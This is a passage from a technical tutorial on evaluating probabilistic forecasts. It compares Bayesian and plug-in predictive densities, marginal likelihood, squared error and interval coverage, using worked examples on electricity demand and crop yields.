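This guarantee holds on average over the prior, but it can fail badly at a particular parameter value. Suppose the utility's prior for mean demand is centered at 100 with a standard deviation of 1, but the true mean is 110. After five days, its Bayesian forecast loses 0.45 nats on average, compared with 0.10 for the plug-in forecast.

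Aitchison's second result does not have this weakness. For a normal distribution with known variance, the flat-prior predictive density dominates the plug-in density, meaning that its expected loss is lower whatever the true mean is.

For other families, *Asymptotic Properties of Bayesian Predictive Densities* (2015) cites a result due to Komaki and Hartigan that, in large samples, some predictive density beats a plug-in density unless the mean mixture curvature is zero. This curvature measures roughly how far an average of neighbouring members of the family lies outside it. It is zero for the rain model, because an average of several chances of rain is another chance of rain. A Bayesian rain forecast is therefore a plug-in forecast with a smoothed estimate.

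The case for a wider forecast depends on using the log score or a similar criterion. The log score corresponds to a divergence that averages over the true distribution. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (Marchand and Sadeghkhani, 2017) also studies the reverse divergence, which averages over the forecast. Under that divergence, the best Bayesian forecast for an exponential family is a plug-in density.

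### A normal mean with known variance

Let the variance be 1, and let the forecaster use the average of $i$ outcomes as the mean of a normal forecast with variance $v$. The squared forecast error has expected value $1+1/i$, so the expected loss relative to the true distribution is

$$\frac12\left[\ln v+\frac{1+1/i}{v}-1\right].$$

The plug-in forecast has $v=1$ and loses $1/(2i)$. The loss is smallest at $v=1+1/i$, the variance of the flat-prior predictive density, where it equals

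$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac1i\right).$$

After one outcome, the expected loss is 0.50 nats for the plug-in forecast and 0.35 for the Bayesian one. After ten, the losses are 0.050 and 0.048. The expected Bayesian losses for outcomes 2 to $n$ sum to exactly ½ ln $n$, because $\ln(1+1/i)=\ln(i+1)-\ln i$ and all but the first and last terms cancel. The sum for the refitted plug-in forecasts is about 0.29 nats higher, however long the record is.

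An advantage that small can easily be reversed on a real record. For days 2 to 5, the town's refitted plug-in score was −14.77 nats and the Bayesian score was −14.96. The four squared errors happened to add up to 376, well below the 608 expected under the model, so the narrower plug-in forecasts did better.

When forecasting several quantities at once, the flat prior is no longer the best choice. George and colleagues consider independent normal quantities with a common known variance, such as demand in several similar towns. With three or more towns, a prior that pulls all the estimated means towards a chosen point gives forecasts that dominate the flat-prior ones. This gain does not justify plugging in estimates, because *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) proves that, in this normal problem, every forecast that no other forecast dominates is Bayesian under some prior, possibly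 an improper one.

### When the variance is unknown too

The plug-in density does much worse if the utility must also estimate the standard deviation. A few outcomes can lie close together by chance, and the fitted density is then far too narrow.

With the prior density $1/\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation, the predictive density for the next outcome is a Student-t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centre $\bar y$ (the sample mean) and scale $s\sqrt{1+1/n}$, where $s^2$ is the sum of squared deviations divided by $n-1$. Kato (2008), in *Improved prediction for a multivariate normal distribution with unknown mean and variance*, notes that Aitchison's arguments also cover this case. The Student-t forecast dominates the plug-in normal, whether the plugged-in variance has divisor $n$ (maximum likelihood) or $n-1$ (unbiased).

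For the town's five days of demand, the plug-in normal has mean 102 and standard deviation 7.1, and the Student-t forecast has four degrees of freedom and a scale of 8.7. The plug-in forecast's log density is 0.26 nats higher than the Student-t's if demand on day 6 is 102, but 4.3 nats lower if demand is 130.

The expected loss of each forecast has an exact formula when the outcomes are normal. For the plug-in forecast, the calculation needs the averages of $\ln\hat\sigma^2$ and $1/\hat\sigma^2$. The sum of squared deviations, divided by the true variance, has a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The average of its logarithm is $\psi\big(\tfrac{n-1}2\big)+\ln 2$, where $\psi$, the digamma function, is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The average of its reciprocal is $1/(n-3)$. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts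 by the Ignorance score*, use these facts to find the loss for the unbiased variance. With the maximum-likelihood variance it is

$$\frac12\left[\psi\Big(\frac{n-1}2\Big)-\ln\frac n2\right]+\frac{n+1}{2(n-3)}-\frac12 .$$

For the Student-t forecast, the forecast error divided by $s\sqrt{1+1/n}$ has exactly the Student-t distribution with $\nu=n-1$ degrees of freedom. The expected log loss is therefore the entropy $H_\nu$ of that distribution plus the average logarithm of the scale. The entropy, from Cook (2022), in *Entropy of a Student t distribution*, is

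$$H_\nu=\frac{\nu+1}2\left[\psi\Big(\frac{\nu+1}2\Big)-\psi\Big(\frac\nu2\Big)\right]+\ln\Big(\sqrt\nu\,B\big(\tfrac\nu2,\tfrac12\big)\Big),$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Subtracting the entropy of the true normal distribution leaves an expected loss of

$$H_{n-1}+\frac12\left[\psi\Big(\frac{n-1}2\Big)-\ln\frac{n-1}2\right]+\frac12\ln\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)-\frac12\ln(2\pi e).$$

At $n=5$ the four terms sum to 1.682 − 0.135 + 0.091 − 1.419 = 0.219. The table compares both losses with the large-sample formula $p/(2n)$, which equals $1/n$ for two parameters.

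| Outcomes used in the fit | Plug-in normal (nats) | Student-t (nats) | Large-sample formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With three outcomes, the plug-in forecast has an infinite expected loss because very small variance estimates are too common. Any single score is still finite, so an analyst would occasionally see a very large loss. Switching to the unbiased variance estimate lowers the plug-in loss at $n=5$ to 0.56 nats, which is still more than twice the Student-t loss.

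The Student-t forecast can also be improved. In *Inadmissibility of the best equivariant predictive density in the unknown variance case*, Boisbunon and Maruyama (2014) prove that another forecast dominates it even for one or two quantities. They call this surprising given the results for known variance.

### The marginal likelihood as a sum of forecasts

A Bayesian model assigns a density to the whole record by averaging over the prior:

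$$p(y_{1:n})=\int p_\theta(y_{1:n})\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

By the chain rule, a model's log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log scores of its Bayesian predictive densities. It is therefore a prequential log-likelihood in which the first forecast comes from the prior alone. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor.

If the model treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the total Bayesian log score is the same in every order. For example, reordering the town's data as 112, 93, 108, 96, 101 leaves its Bayesian score at −14.96 nats, while the refitted plug-in score falls from −14.77 to −15.20. Fong and Holmes (2019) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that, within a broad class of scores for Bayesian forecasts, only the log score has this property.

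The log marginal likelihood is also exactly equal to a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each number $p$ of held-out observations from 1 to $n$. Each cross-validation score is the average log score per held-out observation over all possible test sets of size $p$. Five observations have 31 possible test sets, but a single integral gives the whole sum.

The Bayesian score also avoids the variance ratio that distorts refitted plug-in scores when a model is wrong. For the town's demand, the flat-prior score falls short of the maximized log-likelihood by exactly ½ ln $n$ whatever the data, if both leave out the constant part for day 1. If the model fixes the standard deviation at 10 and the true value is 20, the shortfall after 100 days is still 2.3 nats, compared with an average of 10.4 for the refitted score.

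In larger models the same penalty comes from approximating the integral near its peak. If $\hat J$ is the average curvature of the negated log-likelihood at the maximum, then for a regular model with $p$ parameters

$$\ln p(y_{1:n})\approx\max_\theta\ell(\theta)-\frac p2\ln n+\ln\pi(\hat\theta)+\frac p2\ln 2\pi-\frac12\ln\det\hat J .$$

The ln $n$ term arises because the log-likelihood's curvature grows in proportion to $n$, whether or not the model is correct. *FBMS* (2025), which describes an R package for Bayesian model selection, uses the first two terms plus a constant as its approximation under one standard prior.

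### How much the prior matters

The drawback of using the marginal likelihood is that it depends on the prior through the term $\ln\pi(\hat\theta)$. Making each parameter's prior ten times as wide lowers its density near the estimate about tenfold, which reduces the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 nats per parameter, even though the posterior may hardly change.

Fong and Holmes demonstrate this with 100 simulated observations from a straight line with known noise. They compare a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve, and vary the prior variance of every coefficient except the intercept.

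| Prior variance | Constant (nats) | Straight line, true (nats) | Quadratic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

Under the widest prior, the constant scores 2 nats higher than the true model, so an analyst who chose that prior to be neutral would have decided the comparison in favor of the constant model. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide and lowers the straight line's score by 4.55 nats, close to ln 100 = 4.61. The quadratic loses twice as much because the prior applies to two of its coefficients rather than one.

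Most of this loss comes from the earliest forecasts, so Fong and Holmes propose starting the score after a training phase and averaging over random choices of the training data. Training on only 10% of the data is enough to put the true model ahead again under the widest prior. They calculate that 10% of the terms in the full marginal likelihood come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the available data.

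Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, are less worried about proper priors and call their effect typically negligible for models of different dimension. The prior's contribution stays bounded as the record grows, while the complexity penalty grows with ln $n$ and a real difference in divergence from the truth grows with $n$. This argument is sound for long records, but the prior still reversed the ranking in the regression example, which had 100 observations.

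### Improper priors and other scores

A flat prior on the whole real line is improper because its integral is infinite, so its height $c$ is arbitrary. The posterior does not depend on $c$, but the log marginal likelihood contains $\ln c$. If Model A fixes mean demand at 100 and Model B gives it a flat prior, raising $c$ from 1 to 1,000 adds 6.9 nats to B's log marginal likelihood and leaves A's unchanged.

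The arbitrary constant in an improper prior cancels if all the models share that prior for the same parameter. *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026) concludes that the usual ban on improper priors in model selection is therefore too broad. For nested models, where each extends a simpler one, it allows an improper prior only on a parameter common to all of them.

Another solution is to leave the first few outcomes out of the score. After day 1 the town's posterior is proper, so the score for days 2 to 5 is well defined. But a model with ten parameters may need ten or more outcomes before its forecasts are proper, and a fair comparison then requires dropping those outcomes for every model. Dawid and Musio point out that this can waste relevant information.

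They suggest replacing the log score with the Hyvärinen score, which ignores constant factors in the density. For a single outcome, this score is

$$H(p,y)=2\,\frac{d^2}{dy^2}\ln p(y)+\left(\frac{d}{dy}\ln p(y)\right)^2,$$

and lower is better. Multiplying $p$ by $c$ adds ln $c$ to ln $p(y)$, and differentiation removes it.

The choice of model can depend on how the analyst applies the score. In one example, the outcomes have variance 1, model $M_1$ has mean 0, and model $M_2$ estimates the mean under a flat prior. Applying the multivariate version of the score once to the joint density of the record gives the same choice as AIC. If the true mean is 0, that choice is $M_2$ in 16% of records, regardless of their length.

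Adding up the scores of the successive one-day forecasts works better. When the true mean is 0, $M_1$ has an expected score of −1 on day $i$ and $M_2$ has −1 + 1/$i$, so $M_1$'s lead grows like ln $n$. When the true mean is some other value $\theta$, $M_1$ falls behind by about $\theta^2$ a day. In the long run, the prequential version selects the right model in both cases. Dawid and Musio argue that this holds fairly generally, but note that a simpler model may win if its error is small enough.

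The Hyvärinen score lacks several advantages of the log score. Its total is not a log-likelihood, so one model's lead over another cannot be converted into a likelihood ratio or a gambler's profit. The total also depends on the unit of measurement and, according to Fong and Holmes, can change with the order of exchangeable data. The score requires a smooth density, so it cannot be applied directly to counts.

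*Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) chooses a tuning constant with the energy score, a relative of the CRPS that compares simulated values with the outcome. It does not use the log score because the forecast combines a continuous density with point masses, so the log score on held-out data is not well defined.

*Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (Choi, Spencer and Dey, 2026) proposes an alternative to the log score that limits the penalty for an outcome with very low density. In its example, 80% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and 20% from one with standard deviation 10, both centred on 0. The log score can rank a heavy-tailed model centred on 3 above a standard normal model that describes most of the data well. Whether limiting the penalty is desirable depends on the use of the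 forecast, since a utility may care most about the rare days of extreme demand. The method scores each observation using all the others, so it is not prequential.

Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, apply prequential scores to the parameters within one model. Their posterior is proportional to

$$\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\gamma L_T(\theta)},$$

where $L_T(\theta)$ is the total loss of the forecasts from parameter value $\theta$ and $\gamma$ sets its weight. With log loss and $\gamma=1$, this is the ordinary posterior. Other losses make the method usable for neural-network weather models that can simulate forecasts but cannot calculate their densities.

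### Computing the Bayesian score

Few models have a predictive density as simple as the normal or Student-t, so analysts usually draw several thousand parameter values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo and average the model's density over the draws. They must average the densities before taking the logarithm, because averaging the logarithms would give a lower score.

*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) finds that this averaging works particularly well. It requires a formula for the density given the parameters. Without one, the analyst has to simulate outcomes and estimate a density from them. Such estimates are reliable for the log score only under much stricter conditions than for the CRPS.

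A prequential score requires a new posterior before every forecast, so 90 forecasts can require 90 long simulations. Fong and Holmes suggest reweighting the draws from one posterior to approximate another, since similar data give similar posteriors.

### Keeping the model and the method apart

Suppose two analysts fit the same normal model, with unknown mean and variance, to 100 days of normally distributed demand. Both start forecasting after day 5, one with maximum-likelihood estimates plugged into the normal density and the other with the Student-t density. The second analyst's prequential log-likelihood is expected to be 1.8 nats higher, a likelihood ratio of 6, and more than half of that difference comes from the first three forecasts. The difference comes from how the analysts handle parameter uncertainty, but a reader who thought they were using different models might take it as evidence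 about demand.

A comparison between models should use the same kind of forecast density for each. If one model's Bayesian density takes too much computation, scoring the other model with both its Bayesian and plug-in densities at least measures how much the choice of density affects that model's score. Using different kinds of density for different models is appropriate only for choosing between complete forecasting systems.

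Siegert and colleagues found the same confusion in seasonal forecasts of European summer temperatures. They fitted a normal curve to each ensemble (a set of simulations of the same season) by plugging in its mean and variance. Large, simple ensembles based on past climate had better expected log scores than smaller ensembles from a physical model. After they corrected for the estimation loss, the physical model had the better score. But that loss still lowers the expected score of a user who receives only the small ensemble.

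Using plug-in forecasts for every model only partly removes the problem. With three normally distributed outcomes, the plug-in normal forecast has an infinite expected loss. A plug-in Student-t forecast with four degrees of freedom has a finite expected loss, although its shape is wrong, because its heavy tails limit the loss when the variance is badly estimated. In short records, a heavy-tailed model may therefore score better because the parameters are uncertain rather than because the data have heavy tails. One way to check is to score both models with Bayesian predictive densities.

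## Comparison with mean squared prediction error

The plug-in and Bayesian forecasts for the town's sixth day have different standard deviations, 10 and 10.95, but the same mean, 102. Whatever demand turns out to be, both will miss it by the same amount, so squared error cannot separate them. For point forecasts $f_t$ of $m$ outcomes, the mean squared prediction error is

$$\text{MSPE}=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}(y_t-f_t)^2 .$$

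Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the outcomes.

The best point forecast under this measure is the true conditional mean $\mu_t$, the average outcome given everything that came before. If the outcome has a finite variance, its expected squared error given the past splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y_t-f_t)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(Y_t)+(\mu_t-f_t)^2 .$$

The forecaster cannot change the first part, and the second is zero only if $f_t=\mu_t$. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that squared error, applied to the mean of a forecast distribution, is a proper scoring rule. It is not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean has the same expected squared error. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, forecasts with mean 100 and standard deviations of 10 and 20 both have an expected MSPE of 100. Their expected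 log scores differ by 0.32 nats a day, or 32 nats over 100 days.

On held-out data, MSPE penalizes overfitting, but only in the mean. In large samples, half of a normal model's estimation loss comes from estimating the variance, which has no effect on MSPE.

### When the two rankings agree

Suppose every model forecasts a normal distribution with its own mean $f_t$ but the same known variance $\sigma^2$ each day. The log densities then add up to

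$$-\frac m2\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{m}{2\sigma^2}\,\text{MSPE}.$$

The first term is the same for every model, so the log score is a decreasing linear function of MSPE and the two rankings must agree. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, justifies squared error theoretically by noting that the model with the lowest mean squared error is also the most likely if errors are normal and independent with a constant variance.

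The value of $\sigma^2$ affects how strong the evidence looks but not how the models rank. If two models have MSPEs of 105 and 110 over 100 days, the better one leads by 2.5 nats (a likelihood ratio of 12) when $\sigma=10$ and by 10 nats (a likelihood ratio of 22,000) when $\sigma=5$.

In practice each model usually has its own variance $s^2$, estimated from its errors on the training data. If the analyst keeps that estimate throughout the test period, the score is

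$$-\frac m2\ln(2\pi s^2)-\frac{m\,\text{MSPE}}{2s^2}.$$

A model with a lower MSPE can now lose because its variance is wrong. Let $r=\text{MSPE}/s^2$, the ratio of the actual squared error to the predicted one. The same score is then

$$-\frac m2\ln(2\pi e\,\text{MSPE})-\frac m2\,(r-1-\ln r).$$

The first term ranks the models by MSPE, and the second is a penalty for misstating the variance. The penalty is zero when $r=1$, and it is larger for understating the variance than for overstating it by the same factor. The penalty is 0.81 nats per outcome if a model's errors are typically twice as large as it predicted, and 0.32 if they are half as large.

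Some analysts instead fit each model's variance to the test errors themselves. Then $s^2$ equals the MSPE, the penalty disappears, and the sum becomes

$$-\frac m2\ln(2\pi e\,\text{MSPE}).$$

This version again ranks models by MSPE. A model whose RMSE is 1% lower than its rival's gains about 1 nat of log-likelihood per 100 outcomes. But it is not prequential, and it provides no evidence beyond the MSPE.

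### A worked reversal

Suppose the utility tests two demand models on 100 days. Model A uses many weather variables and was trained on only a short record, so its training errors were small. Model B is simpler.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation estimated in training | 6 | 10.5 |
| RMSE on the test days | 10 | 11 |
| MSPE on the test days | 100 | 121 |
| Log score with the training variance (nats) | −410.0 | −381.9 |
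| Part of that score lost through the variance (nats) | 37.8 | 0.2 |
| Log score with the variance refitted to the test errors (nats) | −372.2 | −381.7 |

A has the better point forecasts, but B's log score is 28 nats higher. With refitted variances, A's log score is 9.5 nats higher. Without refitting, B would still score higher over more test days, because both terms of the score grow in proportion to $m$. A would have scored higher with any training standard deviation between about 7.5 and 14.2, so only a large error in the variance could put B ahead.

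B had the better forecast distributions by log score, but A had the better means by mean squared prediction error. The utility could combine A's means with B's standard deviation, which would have given a log score of −372.4, better than either model as issued. An analyst who looked only at the log scores might have discarded A, even though its point forecasts were more useful.

### Variances that change from day to day

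Data are heteroskedastic if their variance changes, as it would if demand were harder to forecast in hot weather. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 on half the days and 15 on the other half. One model forecasts these changes correctly, and a second always uses the average variance, 125. If their means are both correct, their expected MSPEs are equal. The first model's expected lead in log score is

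$$\frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the variances}}{\text{geometric mean of the variances}}=\frac12\ln\frac{125}{75}=0.26$$

nats a day. The lead grows as the variances become more unequal.

Heteroskedasticity can also make MSPE and the log score rank two models differently when both have the correct variances. Suppose Model A's mean is correct on quiet days and 4 too high on volatile ones, while Model B's is 3 too high on quiet days and correct on volatile ones. B has the lower expected MSPE, 129.5 against 133. But the log score divides each squared error by that day's variance, so B's errors on quiet days lower its score more than A's errors on volatile days lower A's. Over 100 days, A's expected log score is 7.2 nats higher. If the utility's costs depend on the squared error in megawatt-hours, regardless of the weather, it should still prefer B's point forecasts.

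*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) applies its method to combining inflation forecasts from surveys whose members come and go, and reports gains in log score an order of magnitude larger than its gains in RMSE. The method widens the forecast when a member leaves, and the gains were concentrated in periods of high turnover.

A model can get a better log score without correctly explaining the spread of the data. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 outcomes whose variance rose with an input, then fitted a straight line with a fixed noise variance that was too small. When they artificially inflated the uncertainty about the line's coefficients, the forecasts kept the same centre but became wider. They therefore covered more of the data, and the log score on 10,000 test outcomes rose. Under the exact posterior,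 the 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. In the best-scoring version it was −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so a researcher using that version could no longer have concluded that the input had any effect.

### How often each criterion finds the true model

In *Model Selection Criteria Using Likelihood Functions and Out-of-Sample Performance*, Norwood, Ferrier and Lusk (2001) proposed that economists rank models by their log-likelihood on held-out data. They objected that squared and absolute errors penalize a large miss even if the model had predicted that one was likely.

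They tested the proposal in 4,000 simulations. Each had nine candidate models, which combined three transformations of the inputs with three variance equations. The variance could be constant, depend on one input, or depend on the product of two inputs. One of the nine models had generated the data, always with normal errors. In samples of fewer than 60 outcomes, they forecast each outcome from models fitted to all the others. In larger samples, they fitted the models to the first half and scored them on the second, which gives a fixed-fit plug-in score.

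| Criterion | True model chosen |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 16% |
| RMSE | 14% |
| Mean absolute error | 13% |
| Likelihood scoring | 12% |
| Choosing at random | 11% |

The log-likelihood beats RMSE by a statistically significant but small margin, and all four rates are low. If RMSE chose the variance equation by chance, its 14% would mean it found the right transformation 42% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. The inputs mostly lay between 60 and 140, where a logarithm, a square root and a straight line have similar shapes.

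The simulated variances were also hard to tell apart. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the standard deviation of the errors varied by at most a factor of two across the range of the inputs. If so, using the true variance equation instead of a constant variance raised the expected log-likelihood by at most about 0.013 nats per outcome. Ten of the thirteen possible sample sizes were 120 or less, so most tests had no more than 60 held-out outcomes and an expected gain below 1 nat.

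In the smallest samples, estimation error could easily outweigh such a gain. When a model with 21 coefficients is fitted to 30 outcomes, the squared residuals average only about 30% of the true variance. The researchers corrected for this only in the models with constant variance, so the log-likelihood probably favoured those models in the smallest samples even when the true variance was not constant.

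The tests did not show that likelihood scoring, an earlier proposal by Dierson and Manfredo, did better than guessing. The reason may be that its formula divides each error by the predicted standard deviation and sums the Student-t densities at these standardized errors, but omits the factor that makes wide densities lower. A model can therefore raise its score by predicting a very large variance, which brings every standardized error close to zero.

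The log-likelihood had a larger advantage in a later simulation designed to resemble crop yields. *How Are Crop Yields Distributed?* (Norwood, Roberts and Lusk, 2002) reports that the log-likelihood identified the true distribution among twelve possible forms 25% of the time, significantly more often than RMSE, AIC and six other criteria.

Finding the true model is a different aim from forecasting well. In one simulation in *Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models* (2018), several simpler, misspecified models had a lower mean squared error than the correctly specified one. Choosing one of these models would count as a failure in a test like Norwood's, even though its point forecasts were better.

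### Six models of crop yields

An insurer needs the probability of a poor harvest to set crop insurance premiums, and an expected yield alone does not provide it. Norwood and colleagues therefore used held-out log-likelihood to compare six published models of crop yields. They tested the models on corn, soybeans and wheat, each for the US Cornbelt as a whole and for 60 counties, which made 183 cases. They left out five years at a time, fitted the models to the remaining years and scored them on the omitted ones.

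| Model | How it describes yields | County cases won, of 180 | Cornbelt log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiparametric | Smoothed distribution of percentage deviations from a trend | 104 | −355 |
| Gamma | Distance below a maximum yield that changes over time | 27 | −∞ |
| Beta | Fraction of a constant maximum yield | 24 | −∞ |
| Stochastic trend | Possibly skewed deviations from a drifting trend, with no trend in the variance | 18 | −363 |
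| Normal | Normal deviations from a trend, with a variance that can also follow a trend | 4 | −27,065 |
| Multivariate | Possibly skewed deviations with changing variance, allowing for correlation between crops | 3 | −3,622 |

The semiparametric model ranked first most often for every crop. But when the researchers resampled the yearly scores in the county cases it had won, it ranked first again only about 62% of the time on average.

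They attribute most of the other models' losses to variance equations that performed poorly on the omitted years. In the Cornbelt results, for example, a single year contributed −26,405 nats to the normal model's total. If one crop was responsible, its yield was about 230 forecast standard deviations from the mean. The model had predicted a very small variance for the early 1950s, and a ranking by prediction error alone would not have exposed the mistake. The gamma and beta models failed instead because yields exceeded the maximum that each allowed, which made their log scores minus infinity.

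The multivariate model also lost because of a few early years. From 1956 onwards, it had the best score, −232 nats against −311 for the next best. The early forecasts were not prequential, since they extended trends from later decades back to the start of the record. A variance that rises over time can shrink almost to zero when a model extends it backwards. The Cornbelt ranking therefore depends heavily on backward forecasts, which an insurer predicting next year's harvest never has to make.

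The published version, *Ranking Crop Yield Models Using Out-of-Sample Likelihood Functions* (Norwood, Roberts and Lusk, 2004), also found that the semiparametric model forecast county yields best. Ramirez, who had devised the multivariate model, and McDonald responded in *Ranking Crop Yield Models* (2006) that how the study specified the parametric models may have affected their ranking. They recommended using the most flexible version of each and cautioned against generalizing from the results. Their objection is plausible, because replacing a model's variance equation can change its log score by thousands of nats even when the distribution family stays the same.

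### The case for squared error

MSPE needs only a point forecast, not a density, so it can compare a statistical model with a physical simulation or an expert who supplies a single number. It is also easier to interpret. An RMSE of 10 megawatt-hours describes the typical size of an error, whereas a log score of −372 nats means little without another model's score for comparison, a drawback Hodson also notes.

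MSPE does not use the predicted variance, so a misstated variance cannot inflate it. The normal crop model's worst year would have added only the squared difference between forecast and yield to the sum being averaged, however small the predicted variance was. MSPE is still sensitive to large misses, but the penalty depends on their size in the units of the yield. This is an advantage when nobody intends to use the predicted variance. Over a long record, MSPE can also identify the better model of the mean.

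Some decisions depend only on the mean of the forecast distribution. If the utility buys power a day ahead and its loss is proportional to the squared error, it should buy the mean. MSPE then measures its loss directly, and a better log score that comes only from the variance does not reduce that loss. But if each megawatt-hour of shortage costs nine times as much as one of surplus, the utility should buy the 90th percentile. For normal forecasts with mean 100, that is 113 if the standard deviation is 10 and 126 if it is 20, even though the two forecasts have the same MSPE.

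For MSPE to be a fair test, the point forecasts must also be means. Gneiting illustrates this with simulated prices of a volatile asset, comparing a statistician who forecasts the true conditional mean with a pessimist who always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because the best forecast under absolute error is the median. An analyst with a model of log demand can easily make the reverse mistake of submitting a median to be scored by squared error. If log demand is normal with mean ln 100 and standard deviation 0.5, exponentiating that mean gives 100, the median of demand. Mean demand is about 113, so submitting 100 adds about 177 to the model's expected MSPE.

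## Comparison with interval coverage

Unlike squared error, interval coverage depends on the spread of the forecasts. If $[a_t,b_t]$ is the interval for day $t$, the empirical coverage over $m$ days is

$$\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{a_t\le y_t\le b_t\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the outcome is inside the interval and 0 if not.

The 50%, 90% and 95% intervals each have their own coverage. The probability integral transform makes it possible to check all of them together. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome,

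$$u_t=F_t(y_t),$$

where $F_t$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. For a normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, demand of 110 has a transform of 0.84. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so it contains the outcome exactly when the transform lies between 0.05 and 0.95. If a forecaster always issues the true distribution of a continuous outcome, the transforms are uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat apart from chance variation.

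Gneiting and colleagues distinguish calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are regardless of the outcomes. They recommend choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Coverage measures one aspect of calibration but does not measure sharpness.

### Good coverage from poor forecasts

Suppose the town's demand has a standard deviation of 10 over the long run, but 5 given the day's temperature. A forecaster who ignores the temperature can give the interval 83.6 to 116.4 every day and cover 90% of outcomes. An interval half as wide, centred on the mean for that day's temperature, also covers 90%. A forecaster could also cover 90% by giving the whole number line on nine days out of ten and an empty interval on the tenth, although none of these intervals is useful.

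A flat transform histogram excludes some poor forecasts but not all of them. The meteorologist Hamill pointed this out in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), which deals with the equivalent histogram for sets of simulations. Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation around his example. In each of 10,000 periods, they drew a mean $\mu_t$ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance 1. Four forecasters competed:

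- The ideal forecaster knows $\mu_t$ and issues the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster averages the true density with a copy of it shifted up or down by 1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster picks one of three wrong forecasts at random. Two have the right variance but a mean that is 0.5 too high or too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69.

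| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Average log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 |

All four histograms were essentially flat. In Hamill's case, two errors nearly cancel. Forecasts with the wrong mean put too many transforms near 0 and 1, and forecasts with too large a variance put too many in the middle. Together, these errors change the expected share of transforms below any given value by at most 0.32 percentage points.

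The log score separates the forecasters easily. The ideal forecaster beats Hamill's by an average of 0.11 nats per outcome and the climatological one by 0.34, so its expected leads after 100 outcomes would be 11 and 34 nats.

Average coverage can also hide errors that depend on conditions. In the earlier example of changing variance, demand had a standard deviation of 5 on quiet days and 15 on volatile ones, and one model always used the average variance. Its 90% intervals cover 89% of outcomes overall, but almost 100% on quiet days and only 78% on volatile ones. An engineer planning for volatile days would see outcomes fall outside the intervals more than twice as often as expected.

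Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found a related problem in forecasts of UK wind speeds. None of the three types of model they tested, which ranged from simple parametric methods to generative neural networks, was calibrated for extreme winds. Penalizing this miscalibration during training reduced it but made the forecasts worse overall.

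### Why "closest to nominal" is a poor rule

An analyst with several models might choose the one whose coverage is closest to the stated level. If the outcomes are independent and the true coverage is 90%, the standard error over 100 outcomes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model covers exactly 90 outcomes out of 100 in only 13% of records. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 outcomes, and more if neighbouring days tend to miss together.

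Suppose one model has the correct standard deviation of 10 and another uses 9.2, so that its 90% intervals cover only 87% of outcomes. The second model's coverage is closer to 90% in about 27% of 100-day records, and the two tie in another 10%. The log score does not do much better. It favors the second model in about 29% of records, because an 8% error in the standard deviation is hard to detect in 100 days.

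The rule does much worse when the models differ in sharpness. Suppose the utility's weather model has the right mean for each day's temperature but a standard deviation of 4.7 when the true value is 5. Its 90% intervals cover 88% of outcomes, while the constant interval from long-run data covers 90%. With 100 days of data, either one's observed coverage could be closer to 90%. With enough data, the rule will almost certainly choose the constant interval, although the weather model's intervals are less than half as wide and its log score is 0.69 nats a day higher than the long-run distribution's.

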